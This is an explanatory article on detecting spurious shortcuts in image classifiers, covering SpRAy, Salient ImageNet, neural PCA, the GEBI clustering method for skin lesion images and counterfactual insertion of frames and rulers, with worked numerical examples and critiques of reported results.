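SpRAy missed the colour in some of the networks that relied on it. When the coloured digit was 8, for example, τ was close to zero even though colouring the test images caused the network to make errors. This is probably because a tint covers the whole digit and has no separate location in an attribution map. Maps of coloured and uncoloured eights can then look much the same, even if the network processes the images differently. A class with a low score may therefore still be biased, and so may a model in which the screen finds nothing.

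The result also depends on where in the network the software looks for clusters, so a class may stand out at one layer but not at another. Anders and colleagues computed τ at several layers as well as at the pixels. Simple artifacts in a fixed position separated best at the pixels. The network used people's upper bodies as a clue for swimming trunks, and these separated best at a deeper layer, where the network represents more complex shapes.

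*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares SpRAy with Detect, a new method that changes individual features in generated images. SpRAy did not reliably identify spurious patterns, especially when the irrelevant features appeared together with the real features of the class. Detect found large differences in how much models of similar accuracy relied on particular features. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it fits SpRAy's difficulty with shortcuts that are present throughout a class.

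### Salient ImageNet: five neurons per class

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) ranked neurons instead of classes. It used the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the output of a ResNet-50 network. The network was adversarially robust, meaning its training had included images altered slightly to cause errors. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise, such as water or branches.

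Their importance score for neuron *j* and class *i* is

IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's average output over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class, and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting the neuron to the class score. Their product is the neuron's average contribution to that score. Ranking neurons by this product can reveal a feature that leads to correct answers for the wrong reason. An earlier method could miss such a feature because it looked for neurons linked to the network's mistakes. Some later methods rank internal features by gradients instead.

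Singla and Feizi took the five highest-scoring neurons for each of 232 classes, chosen to include those with the highest and lowest accuracy across several models. For each neuron, paid online workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heat maps of the relevant areas, and versions of the photographs altered to strengthen the feature. The workers then decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 neurons, making 5,800 judgments.

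By majority vote, workers labelled 160 neurons, spread over 93 classes, as spurious and the other 1,000 as core features, which belong to the object. They labelled all five neurons as spurious for the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. They labelled more neurons as spurious at ranks four and five than at the top ranks, which suggests that the study would have found more spurious neurons further down the list.

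The researchers then extended each label to the 65 photographs of the class with the highest activations for that neuron. To check this step for the 160 spurious neurons, they asked workers to compare the five photographs with the highest activations among the 65 to the five with the lowest. For 152 neurons, or 95%, most workers agreed that the same feature was highlighted in both groups. The researchers can therefore locate a feature in many photographs after people have looked at only five.

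Singla and Feizi tested whether other networks used these features by adding random noise to the highlighted regions. They used noise instead of black patches because a network not trained on images with black patches might fail for that reason alone. For the class "drake", a male duck, a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

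Few of the other results are this clear. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core feature. This comparison is lenient because it can set the most damaging spurious feature against the least damaging core feature. Across the whole dataset, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. The test is good evidence that the networks use the surroundings of objects, but not that the surroundings alone would make them predict the class. The method also has a limitation similar to SpRAy's. Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss features without a clear location, such as a person's gender or race.

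### Neural PCA: looking for subgroups

Neuhaus and colleagues wanted to find features that trigger a class on their own. They argued that ranking neurons by average contribution can miss features that occur in only some photographs. For example, a complete bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds. If the feeder adds 2 points to the class score in those photographs and nothing in the others, its average contribution is only 0.3. A wing that adds 1 point in every photograph would rank above the feeder. Ranking by variance would put the feeder first, because its contribution has a variance of 0.51 and the wing's is constant.

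Their method, neural PCA, therefore looks for variation. For a photograph *x*, it multiplies the output of each neuron in the next-to-last layer by its weight for class *k*:

ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of neuron outputs, wₖ is the list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which these lists vary most among the training photographs of the class. Each direction can combine many neurons. Its contribution to the class score is

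αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ))

where ψ̄ₖ is the average list for the class. Adding up all the contributions and a constant gives exactly the network's score for the class.

Each class has 2,048 components. The software takes the 128 with the most variance and generates a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase αₗ. It then keeps the ten components whose pictures the network assigns to the class with the most confidence. If a picture contains a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the class. Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially robust network because the pictures from an ordinary one would be meaningless noise.

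One machine learning researcher looked at all 10,000 selected components in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class. A component counted as spurious only if the generated picture mainly contained something other than the class object, the five strongest training photographs consistently contained the same thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed those they disagreed about, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

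Singla and Feizi's approach, once extended to all of ImageNet, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. This total isn't directly comparable with Neuhaus and colleagues', because Singla and Feizi's approach used a weaker criterion and looked at five neurons per class instead of ten components. Neuhaus and colleagues later built a test set for 100 classes. Despite its larger total, Singla and Feizi's approach had found no spurious feature in 46 of them, including hummingbird, koala and freight car.

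### Spurious ImageNet and later networks

To confirm their findings, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. They searched the 9 million pictures in OpenImages and sorted the results by αₗ. For the classes they examined most closely, they checked the top 625 pictures that the robust network assigned to the class. Between 77 and 179 of these did not contain the object but got the same label from three ordinary networks as well. The networks labelled eucalyptus leaves "koala" and graffiti "freight car". They labelled many fountains with a water jet "fireboat", because water jets are more common in training photographs of fireboats.

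The researchers then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the feature but not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to give it the wrong label. This directly confirmed 100 of the 322 features. Because the researchers chose photographs that some networks had already mislabeled, the test set can't show how often networks would mislabel an ordinary photograph of a feeder.

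A network's score is the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the 100 classes. For each class, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the real object than to a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. A score of 1 means that the network always ranks the real object higher, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
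|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Larger mixed collection | 89.8% | 0.919 |

More accurate networks generally relied less on the spurious features, but there were large exceptions. ResNet-101 was more accurate than ResNet-50 but relied on them much more. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, also helped. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, so a network is less likely to merge them with hummingbirds, koalas and flagpoles. Spurious features were still a problem for flagpoles and bookshops.

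Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores, without retraining the network. The robust ResNet-50's mean AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. This is further evidence that the components people had marked as spurious caused some of the errors.

Researchers have continued to find and use shortcuts in ImageNet since these results from 2021 and 2022. Kang and colleagues used its validation photographs to measure how much three vision transformers, a newer type of network, relied on clues outside the object. They excluded pictures in which the object filled much of the frame and examined 26,317 of the remaining ones that all three models classified correctly. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests a new explanation method on the water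 jet, a known shortcut.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the need for a collection of photographs by using an image generator. It adjusted the generator's text prompts until the pictures strongly activated a chosen class. A language model then described what the pictures had in common and which biases they suggested. In a user study, 100 people compared the generated pictures with heat maps from Salient ImageNet. They matched DEXTER's pictures to the heat maps more often by meaning and context, and an earlier method's pictures more often by shape, texture and colour. The study tested whether the pictures resemble features that people had already labelled, so it doesn't show how many unknown biases the method would find.

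Large models that answer questions about images have no fixed list of classes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that labelling every possible spurious feature in these models' web-scale training data is impractical. It tests them by comparing their accuracy on images with and without a particular spurious feature.

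## Skin lesion images: clustering maps together with the images

Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. Most photographs show a dark central patch surrounded by lighter skin. Many also contain artifacts, such as rulers, ink marks, gel bubbles and the black rim of the instrument. Mikołajczyk and colleagues developed GEBI (Global Explanations for Bias Identification) to find which artifacts might influence a classifier that separates benign from malignant lesions. They started from a puzzling 2019 finding that networks classified lesions fairly well even though researchers had painted the lesions black.

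### Classification without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed information from the images in three stages. They first painted the lesion black, which left its outline and the surrounding skin. They then covered it with a black rectangle to hide the outline. Finally, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, which hid the lesion's size and about 70% of the image. At each stage they trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way.

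They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. It is also the area under a curve that plots the share of malignant lesions the classifier catches against the share of benign lesions it wrongly flags, across all possible thresholds. Suppose two malignant lesions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The malignant lesion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, however rare malignant lesions are.

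According to Mikołajczyk and colleagues, the AUC stayed above 73% with the lesions painted black, only about ten percentage points below the result on the original photographs. The rectangles made little further difference. Even with 70% of the picture hidden, the networks exceeded the AUC of 67% that 157 German dermatologists reached in an earlier study, although the comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images. A better comparison is with networks trained on completely black pictures, which scored exactly 50%, so the information must have come from the visible margins.

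Bissoto and colleagues used 872 pictures from a teaching atlas for doctors and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, a larger collection from many clinics. Networks trained on the ISIC pictures and tested on the atlas had lower scores but showed the same pattern, so the two collections may share some biases. The researchers think the surrounding skin is unlikely to contain real medical evidence, because the checklists doctors use require features of the lesion itself.

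The experiment shows that the margins of these pictures contain information about the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on complete photographs uses it, since the networks in the experiment had nothing else to learn from. It also doesn't identify the source of that information. Bissoto and colleagues suspected artifacts but left identifying them to later work. Barata and colleagues had examined lesion images by hand and suspected black frames, skin tone and white reflections, but Mikołajczyk and colleagues warn that manual inspection can miss large-scale patterns.

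### Different features in the same place

SpRAy could search for such patterns, but it compares only where relevance falls, not the image content there. Mikołajczyk and colleagues give the example of a ruler at the bottom of one picture and an unusual lesion structure at the bottom of another. The ruler is an artifact and the structure may be a sign of disease, but SpRAy could put the relevance maps for both pictures in one cluster.

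*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023), by two of the same researchers, adds that people find maps of skin lesions hard to interpret without the photographs. SpRAy's users look at the photographs only after the software has formed the groups.

GEBI clusters each map together with its photograph because maps alone aren't enough, and photographs alone contain no information about what the network does with them.

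### The steps of GEBI

1. The user selects images from one class. Mixing classes makes sense only in special cases, such as a search for an artifact that could occur in every class.
2. The software computes an attribution map for each image.
3. The software preprocesses the images and maps in the same way. For skin lesions, it increases the contrast and applies adaptive histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness values within each part of a picture. This brings out fine structures and reduces differences in lighting.
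4. A method called Isomap reduces each image to 10 numbers and each map to 20.
5. The software joins the two lists, so 30 numbers now represent each image and its map.
6. A clustering algorithm groups these lists, and the user inspects the groups.
7. The user forms a hypothesis about which feature causes bias, and tests it by inserting that feature into images.

The fifth step is the main change from SpRAy. The fourth step replaces SpRAy's method of shrinking each map to a coarse grid. Shrinking would remove the small structures that matter most in dermatology and leave the general colours, which are similar for every lesion.

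### How Isomap shortens an image

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of more than 150,000 numbers, and many clustering algorithms work poorly on such long lists. Isomap is designed to represent each image with a short list of numbers while preserving the distances between images. It measures the distance between two images along a chain of similar images instead of directly.

First, Isomap links each image to its nearest neighbours, much as SpRAy does with maps. The length of each link is the ordinary distance between the two images. Isomap then finds the length of the shortest route through the links between every pair of images. Finally, it places the images in a space with few dimensions so that the straight-line distances there match the route lengths as closely as possible.

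The last step uses eigenvectors. Let D² be the table of squared route lengths between *n* images, and let H be the matrix with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Isomap computes

K = −½ H D² H

If λₘ is the *m*-th largest eigenvalue of K and vₘ is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then the *m*-th number for image *i* is

yᵢₘ = √λₘ × vₘ(i)

Suppose seven points form a U, at (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and Isomap links points that are 1 unit apart. The ends of the U are 2 units apart in a straight line but 6 units apart along the links. K then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 28, and Isomap assigns the points the numbers −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. This straightens the U into a line, so one number per point preserves every route length.

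The user has to choose the number of neighbours carefully. With too many, Isomap could also link the two ends of the U, so the distance between them would fall from 6 to 2 and the points would no longer fit on a line. With too few, the graph can break into pieces with no route between them.

Isomap in its standard form finds neighbours by comparing pixel values, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues are optimistic when they argue that it preserves only the most important information in an image. A thin ruler changes few pixels, so it affects the distance between two photographs much less than a black frame or a difference in skin colour does. Isomap avoids deliberately discarding detail by shrinking the images, but it may still preserve frames much better than it preserves rulers.

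### Joining the image and its map

Once the two lists are joined, the squared distance between two cases is the sum of the squared distance between their images and the squared distance between their maps:

d² = d²(images) + d²(maps)

Suppose pictures 1 and 2 each have a ruler at the bottom, while picture 3 has an unusual lesion structure there. The network assigns relevance to the bottom of all three, and each map is 1 unit from the other two, so clustering the maps alone can't separate the rulers from the lesion structure. As images, the two ruler pictures are 2 units apart, and picture 3 is 6 units from each. When each map is joined with its image, the distance is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, between the ruler pictures, and √(1 + 36), or about 6.1, from either of them to picture 3. Clustering can then group the ruler pictures together and put picture 3 in a different cluster.

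This works only if the two kinds of numbers have similar sizes. If the image distances were ten times smaller, the joined distances would be 1.02 and 1.17, and the images would hardly affect the clusters. Mikołajczyk and colleagues got their best results with about half as many numbers for the image as for the map. Influence depends on how widely the numbers vary, and Isomap's later numbers vary less than its first ones, so the image doesn't necessarily have half as much influence as the map.

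Because GEBI clusters the images along with the maps, it may group photographs that look alike even if the network ignores the feature they share. SpRAy doesn't have this problem because it clusters only the network's explanations. A GEBI user therefore needs to check whether the maps mark the suspected artifact as relevant, and then test whether the artifact changes the predictions.

### Four clusters of lesions

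To test the method, Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained DenseNet121, a widely used 121-layer network, to output a number near 0 for benign lesions and near 1 for malignant ones. They rotated, zoomed, sheared and reflected the training images to add variety. The network reached an AUC of 0.869 on test images, but the blacked-out lesions show that such a score can partly reflect artifacts.

They computed maps with LRP, two variants of it, and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a closely related method that also passes the output score back through the network. All four gave similar results, and the published maps use Deep Taylor Decomposition.

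They chose the number of clusters by the elbow method. For each number of clusters, the user adds up the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. The total normally falls as the number of clusters rises, so the user looks for the bend where further clusters stop helping much. If the totals for one to six clusters were 100, 60, 35, 20, 18 and 17, the bend would be at four. Four also seemed the most suitable number for the lesions. The clusters contained:

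- mostly dark lesions with a clear border
- lesions with a strong texture and many visible structures
- mostly pictures with round or rectangular black frames
- mostly light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler, and some with a single hair or blue markings

The researchers considered the first two clusters desirable because these seemed to reflect the lesions themselves. They identified black frames and rulers as candidate biases from the other two clusters.

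Frames were the obvious feature to investigate in the third cluster, but the pictures in the fourth had several features in common. They could have been grouped mainly because the lesions were light in colour, with little influence from the rulers. Blue markings were another candidate, which the researchers did not test. Clustering narrowed the search to a group of photographs, and a person then had to decide which shared feature to examine.

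The clusters also don't show whether an artifact is linked to a diagnosis. GEBI analyzes one class at a time, so it can reveal that some pictures in a class have frames, but frames might be equally common in the other class. Someone would still have to count the frames in both classes to establish a spurious correlation.

### Clustering maps, images or both

An appendix to the paper compares GEBI with four alternatives. Mikołajczyk and colleagues used the same preprocessing and random seed for all five methods and set the number of clusters to four.

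| What the software clustered | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps only (original SpRAy) | Shrinking | Two large clusters and two small ones, with 14 and 4 images |
| Images only | Shrinking | One large cluster, two small ones with 10 images and 1 image, and one empty |
| Maps only | Isomap | Four clusters of similar size, with framed pictures in all of them |
| Images only | Isomap | Four clusters, based mostly on colour |
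| Maps and images (GEBI) | Isomap | One cluster with framed pictures and another with most of the rulers |

The third and fifth rows are the most useful to compare because they differ only in whether the images were included. With the maps alone, framed pictures were scattered over all four clusters, so a user would probably not have noticed them. Adding the images brought them together. Missing the frames would have mattered, because they later moved the network's predictions far more than rulers did.

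Isomap's contribution is less clear. It produced more evenly sized clusters than shrinking did, but that doesn't necessarily make them better. A cluster of 14 or 4 images could be a few meaningless outliers or a rare artifact. The border pattern in the aeroplane photographs also appeared as a small cluster. Mikołajczyk and colleagues give the sizes of the small lesion clusters but don't say what the images in them had in common. They also didn't try joining shrunken images with shrunken maps, so the comparison can't show whether GEBI needs Isomap once it includes the images.

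Using four clusters throughout makes the comparison simple but may favour GEBI, because four was the number that suited the joined data. A SpRAy user would have chosen the number from the gap between eigenvalues, and might have used two clusters or more than four.

The evidence is also mostly visual. For each method, the appendix shows the first 15 images from each cluster in alphabetical order (19 for one method, according to the caption in the journal version). This prevents the researchers from picking the most convincing examples, but it isn't a random sample. If file names follow the order in which clinics contributed images, the first 15 could all come from one clinic and have been taken with the same equipment.

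Even a random sample of 15 pictures from a cluster would show only how common frames are in that cluster, not how many framed pictures are in the others. If all 15 had frames, a reader could be 95% confident that at least 82% of the cluster did. To measure detection, someone would have to label every picture and report both the share of the cluster that has frames and the share of all framed pictures that are in the cluster. Mikołajczyk and colleagues write that one cluster contains "most" of the lesions with rulers, but they give no count.

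The cluster numbers also differ between the main text, where frames are in cluster 3 and rulers in cluster 4, and the appendix, where frames are in cluster 4 and rulers in cluster 2. This may be harmless, since clustering algorithms number their groups arbitrarily, but without counts readers can't tell how closely the groups matched.

Such informal evaluation was common at the time. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) notes that researchers usually evaluate attribution maps by hand and "rather qualitatively".

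### The choices made by hand

Mikołajczyk and colleagues call GEBI semi-automated and recommend that an expert in the field analyze the clusters. People also made many choices before there were any clusters to analyze:

| Choice | What the researchers did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Analyzed one class at a time | To look for bias within a class |
| Map method | Used Deep Taylor Decomposition, after trying four methods | All four gave similar results |
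| Preprocessing | Increased contrast and equalized brightness | To bring out clinical features and correct white balance |
| Reduction method | Used Isomap | To avoid losing small features |
| Dimensions | Kept 10 numbers per image and 20 per map | Best results |
| Clustering algorithm | Used spectral clustering, after trying seven algorithms | Best results, along with k-means |
| Number of clusters | Chose four | Elbow method |
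| Clusters to pursue | Chose the third and fourth | They contained repeated artifacts |
| Suspected features | Chose frames and rulers | Visual inspection |

The seven clustering algorithms were DBSCAN, k-means, spectral clustering, affinity propagation, mean shift, OPTICS and BIRCH. For some, such as k-means, the user must set the number of clusters. Others, such as DBSCAN, derive it from other settings that the user must also choose. Four map methods and seven algorithms give 28 combinations, before any changes to the preprocessing or the dimensions.

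The researchers give "best results" as a reason but report no numerical score for it, so they presumably judged the clusters by how well they could interpret them. This can favour artifacts that the user already suspects. Black frames were already a suspected artifact in dermatology, and someone who tries many settings may stop when a cluster of frames appears. A setting that isolated an unfamiliar artifact might look worse because the user wouldn't recognise what the pictures had in common.

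This flexibility is acceptable for generating hypotheses, as long as someone tests them afterwards. If a cluster suggests an artifact that the network ignores, the insertion test should show that the network ignores it. But the test can't find an artifact that never formed a cluster or that the user overlooked. So the choices made by hand matter most for the biases that GEBI misses, and the skin lesion study doesn't estimate how many there were.

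One could find out which settings affect the clusters by changing one at a time and counting how often the same images stayed together. Mikołajczyk and colleagues did this informally for the map methods. They also published their code so others could try different algorithms, settings and numbers of clusters.

### How the first author later described GEBI

Agnieszka Mikołajczyk returns to the method in her dissertation, *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, 2023). She first examines a skin lesion dataset by hand to show how laborious the search for bias can be. She then proposes GEBI as an "alternative semi-automatic approach to manual data exploration". "Semi-automatic" is a reasonable description, since GEBI sorts the images and a person interprets the groups.

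The survey she and Grochowski posted the same year is more pessimistic. It describes SpRAy and several other methods, but concludes that there are no guidelines or widely used algorithms for finding bias, and that "the only available option is manual annotation and manual data inspecting". Taken literally, that contradicts the survey's own account of semi-automated methods, but it suggests that GEBI had not become a standard tool three years after its introduction. The group also went back to labelling artifacts by hand for its later work on reducing bias.

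## Inserting black frames and rulers to measure the shift in predictions

Mikołajczyk and colleagues identified two candidate biases from GEBI's clusters, black frames and rulers. To test whether either affects the classifier, they compared its scores for the same photograph with and without the artifact. They did this by adding artifacts to photographs rather than removing existing ones.

### Why add artifacts instead of removing them

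To remove an artifact, such as a ruler lying across a lesion, software has to fill the gap with made-up skin or lesion, and the diagnosis may depend on fine structures there. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, call the removal of frames, pen markings and even hair very difficult, especially when they lie on top of the lesion. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, add that removal can leave traces or create new artifacts, even with inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. If the score changes after removal, the cause could be the missing artifact or a flawed repair.

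A removal test also works only on photographs that contain the artifact. In about 4,000 labelled photographs, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found frames in 5.2% of the benign cases and 26.1% of the malignant ones. At that rate, only about 46 of 884 benign photographs would have a frame to remove, while an insertion test could use nearly all the others.

Inserting a frame tests whether it would move the scores of photographs that lack one, while removing a frame tests whether the scores of framed photographs depend on it. The results can differ, as they did for the mannequin head in ImageNet, which mattered far more when removed than when added. In *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset Does It Matter*, Pewton (2022) removed dark corners, a common form of black frame, from images of skin lesions. This made only a marginal difference to how well networks separated melanoma from other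 lesions, although it helped shift the networks' activations towards the lesion. Adding a frame could still have a large effect, since overall performance can stay the same while individual scores move.

### Counterfactual bias insertion

The insertion test is called counterfactual bias insertion (CBI). "Counterfactual" refers to the question behind it: what would the classifier have predicted for this lesion if the photograph had contained a frame? The test has five steps:

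1. The user chooses a suspected artifact and a way to draw it.
2. The software runs the classifier on every image and stores the scores.
3. It inserts the artifact into every image.
4. It runs the same classifier, without retraining it, on the altered images.
5. It compares the two scores for each image.

The test compares each image with an altered copy of itself, so differences between patients, clinics or cameras can't explain the change in the model's score. The idea also works outside image classification. For a model that assesses loan applicants, Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest changing the applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the output changes.

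### Five ways to summarise the shifts

Let pᵢ be the score for image *i* before the insertion and qᵢ the score afterwards. The prediction shift for that image is

δᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

A test on *n* images produces *n* shifts, which the user can summarise in several ways:

signed mean shift = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

absolute mean shift = (1/n) Σᵢ |δᵢ|

median shift = the middle value when δ₁, …, δₙ are in order of size

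maximum shift = the largest |δᵢ|

share of switched predictions = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the predicted class changes after the insertion and 0 if it stays the same. Shifts are often given in percentage points, so a change from 0.10 to 0.42 is a shift of 32 points.

Suppose someone adds a black frame to five photographs, and the classifier labels a lesion malignant if its score is above 0.5:

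| Image | Score before | Score after | Shift | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | +0.30 | Stays benign |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | +0.32 | Stays benign |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.32 | Switches to malignant |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.77 | +0.32 | Switches to malignant |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | Stays malignant |

The signed mean is 1.16/5 = 0.232. It is lower than the shift for any of the first four images because the fifth score fell. If a frame raised half the scores by 0.30 and lowered the other half by 0.30, the signed mean would be zero, even though the frame changed every score.

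The absolute mean is 1.36/5 = 0.272. Rises and falls can't cancel out in it, but it doesn't show whether the frame makes lesions look malignant, benign, or some malignant and others benign.

The median is 0.32, which describes a typical image well here. It would still be 0.32 if the fifth score had dropped from 0.80 to 0. If an artifact strongly affected 40% of the images and had no effect on the rest, the median would be zero.

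The maximum is also 0.32. It depends on a single image, so it would be the same if the frame had shifted the prediction for only that image.

Two of the five predictions (40%) switched. This share doesn't reflect the shifts in images 1 and 2, whose scores moved about as much as those of images 3 and 4. It also depends on the threshold. At 0.33, three predictions would switch. At 0.75, image 4 would switch to malignant and image 5 to benign. The number of images classified as malignant would stay at one, so comparing only the totals would miss both switches.

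None of these measures takes the correct diagnosis into account, a limitation that Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros point out for the shift and switch measures. The frame has caused two new false alarms if all five lesions are benign, but has corrected two mistakes, though for a bad reason, if all five are malignant. Measuring the effect on accuracy requires labels and a separate performance score, such as the F1 score that later studies used.

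### Results for frames, rulers and red circles

Mikołajczyk and colleagues ran the test on 884 randomly selected photographs, using the same DenseNet121 network whose attribution maps they had clustered. They inserted three objects, one at a time:

- **Black frames**, with the same size and position in every photograph
- **Ruler marks**, with slight variations in size, angle and position
- **Red circles**, one per photograph, placed at random on the skin or the lesion

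Frames and rulers imitate artifacts in the dataset. Red circles do not occur in it, and the researchers included them for comparison. The results are in percentage points:

| Inserted object | Lesion type | Average change | Maximum change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.77 | 62.43 |
| Black frame | Benign | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | Malignant | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.23 | 19.91 |
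| Red circle | Malignant | 2.27 | 15.51 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.50 | 12.78 |

Black frames had by far the largest effect, and it was widespread. Benign images' scores changed by 32.04 points on average and by at most 63.66, so at least 41% of these images must have changed by more than 10 points.

The frames pushed scores towards "malignant". The network classified 31 of the benign photographs as malignant before the frames were added, and 228 after. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report this as 197 switched predictions out of 884, or 22.29%. They note that a black frame usually doesn't cover any part of the lesion.

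The direction of the shift matches the counts from lesion photographs, where frames were five times as common in malignant cases as in benign ones. Those counts come from a later labelling effort and may not match the 2020 training images exactly, but they make it plausible that the network learned the link between frames and malignancy from its data.

### How a 32-point shift can switch only 22% of predictions

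An average shift of 32 points need not change most predictions, because a prediction switches only if its score crosses the threshold. Suppose the frame raised the score of every benign image by exactly 0.32. Only images that started between 0.18 and 0.50 would switch. An image that started at 0.05 would end at 0.37 and still be classified as benign, and one that started at 0.60 was already a false alarm.

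If all 884 photographs were benign, the reported counts would fit this simplified picture with the following starting scores:

| Score before the frame | Number of images | After a shift of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | 656 (74%) | Still benign |
| 0.18 to 0.50 | 197 (22%) | Switched to malignant |
| Above 0.50 | 31 (4%) | Still malignant |

The real shifts varied, so the scores must have been distributed differently. But a classifier that is confident about most benign lesions will generally have many scores far below the threshold, where even a large shift may not change the prediction. Conversely, if a third of the scores were 0.49, a shift of only 2 points would switch a third of the predictions.

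The shifts could still matter for the 656 images that didn't switch. A clinic that wanted to miss fewer cancers might lower the threshold to 0.3, and many of these images would then cross it. A program that ranked patients by urgency would use the scores directly, so any shift could change a patient's place in the queue.

The starting score also affects how far a score can move. Two-class classifiers commonly compute a raw score *z* and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If an artifact always adds 2 to the raw score, an image at 0.05 moves to 0.28 (a shift of 23 points), one at 0.30 moves to 0.76 (46 points), and one at 0.95 moves to 0.99 (4 points).

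This makes the similar averages for malignant and benign lesions harder to interpret. If the mean change of +30.77 points for malignant lesions is signed, their average score before the insertion was at most 0.69, because scores can't exceed 1. So either the network was rather unsure about many malignant lesions, or the table gives absolute changes and some of those scores fell. Photographs that already had a frame also complicate the comparison, because adding a second one may have had little effect.

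### Gaps in the reported numbers

The paper doesn't specify whether "average change" is signed or absolute. It defines the difference only as that between the predictions before and after the insertion, and the asterisk beside the column heading has no footnote. The distinction may not matter much for frames, since Mikołajczyk and colleagues later describe each image as moving about 32 points towards "malignant". It matters more for rulers, because small rises and falls could have cancelled out in a signed average.

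The text also gives a different average for frames: "On average, every output changed by 33%." This can't be an average of the two figures in the table, 30.77 and 32.04, because it is higher than both. It could be a rounding error, a leftover from an earlier calculation, or a relative change. The difference is small and doesn't affect the conclusion.

A larger uncertainty is how the 884 photographs divide between the two classes. The paper describes them as "randomly selected malignant and benign skin lesions", which could mean 884 in total or 884 of each. The rise from 31 to 228 refers to benign photographs only, but the abstract describes the 22% as a share of all images. The increase of 197 is 22% of the benign photographs if there were 884 of them, but 45% if only half of the 884 were benign. Sampling error is smaller, about 3 percentage points either way for a share of 22% among 884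 images.

The 197 is also a net figure, because 228 − 31 = 197. If five of the original 31 false alarms switched to benign, then 202 other images switched to malignant, making 207 switches in total. The paper gives no corresponding count for malignant lesions. A frame that pushes scores upward would probably have helped the network catch more of them, which could have made it look better on a test set where malignant lesions often have frames.

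The method diagram shows a frame raising a score from 0.10 to 0.89. That 79-point shift is larger than the table's maximum of 63.66, so the diagram is probably schematic or uses a photograph from outside the sample.

### Red circles as a control

Mikołajczyk and colleagues propose that a high average change confirms the suspected bias, while a low one suggests the hypothesis may be wrong. They don't define "high". Almost any visible change to a photograph will move a network's score a little, so an average change of 2 points could be evidence of bias or just the usual effect of drawing anything on a picture.

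The red circle provides a point of comparison. It is a control artifact, an inserted object that does not occur in the dataset. The network can't have learned a link between red circles and a diagnosis from pictures that contain no red circles, so its reaction to them indicates how much an arbitrary mark moves the scores. The effect specific to a suspected artifact is then roughly its average shift minus the control's:

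| Suspected artifact | Malignant lesions | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.77 − 2.27 = 28.50 | 32.04 − 1.50 = 30.54 |
| Ruler | 2.21 − 2.27 = −0.06 | 1.23 − 1.50 = −0.27 |

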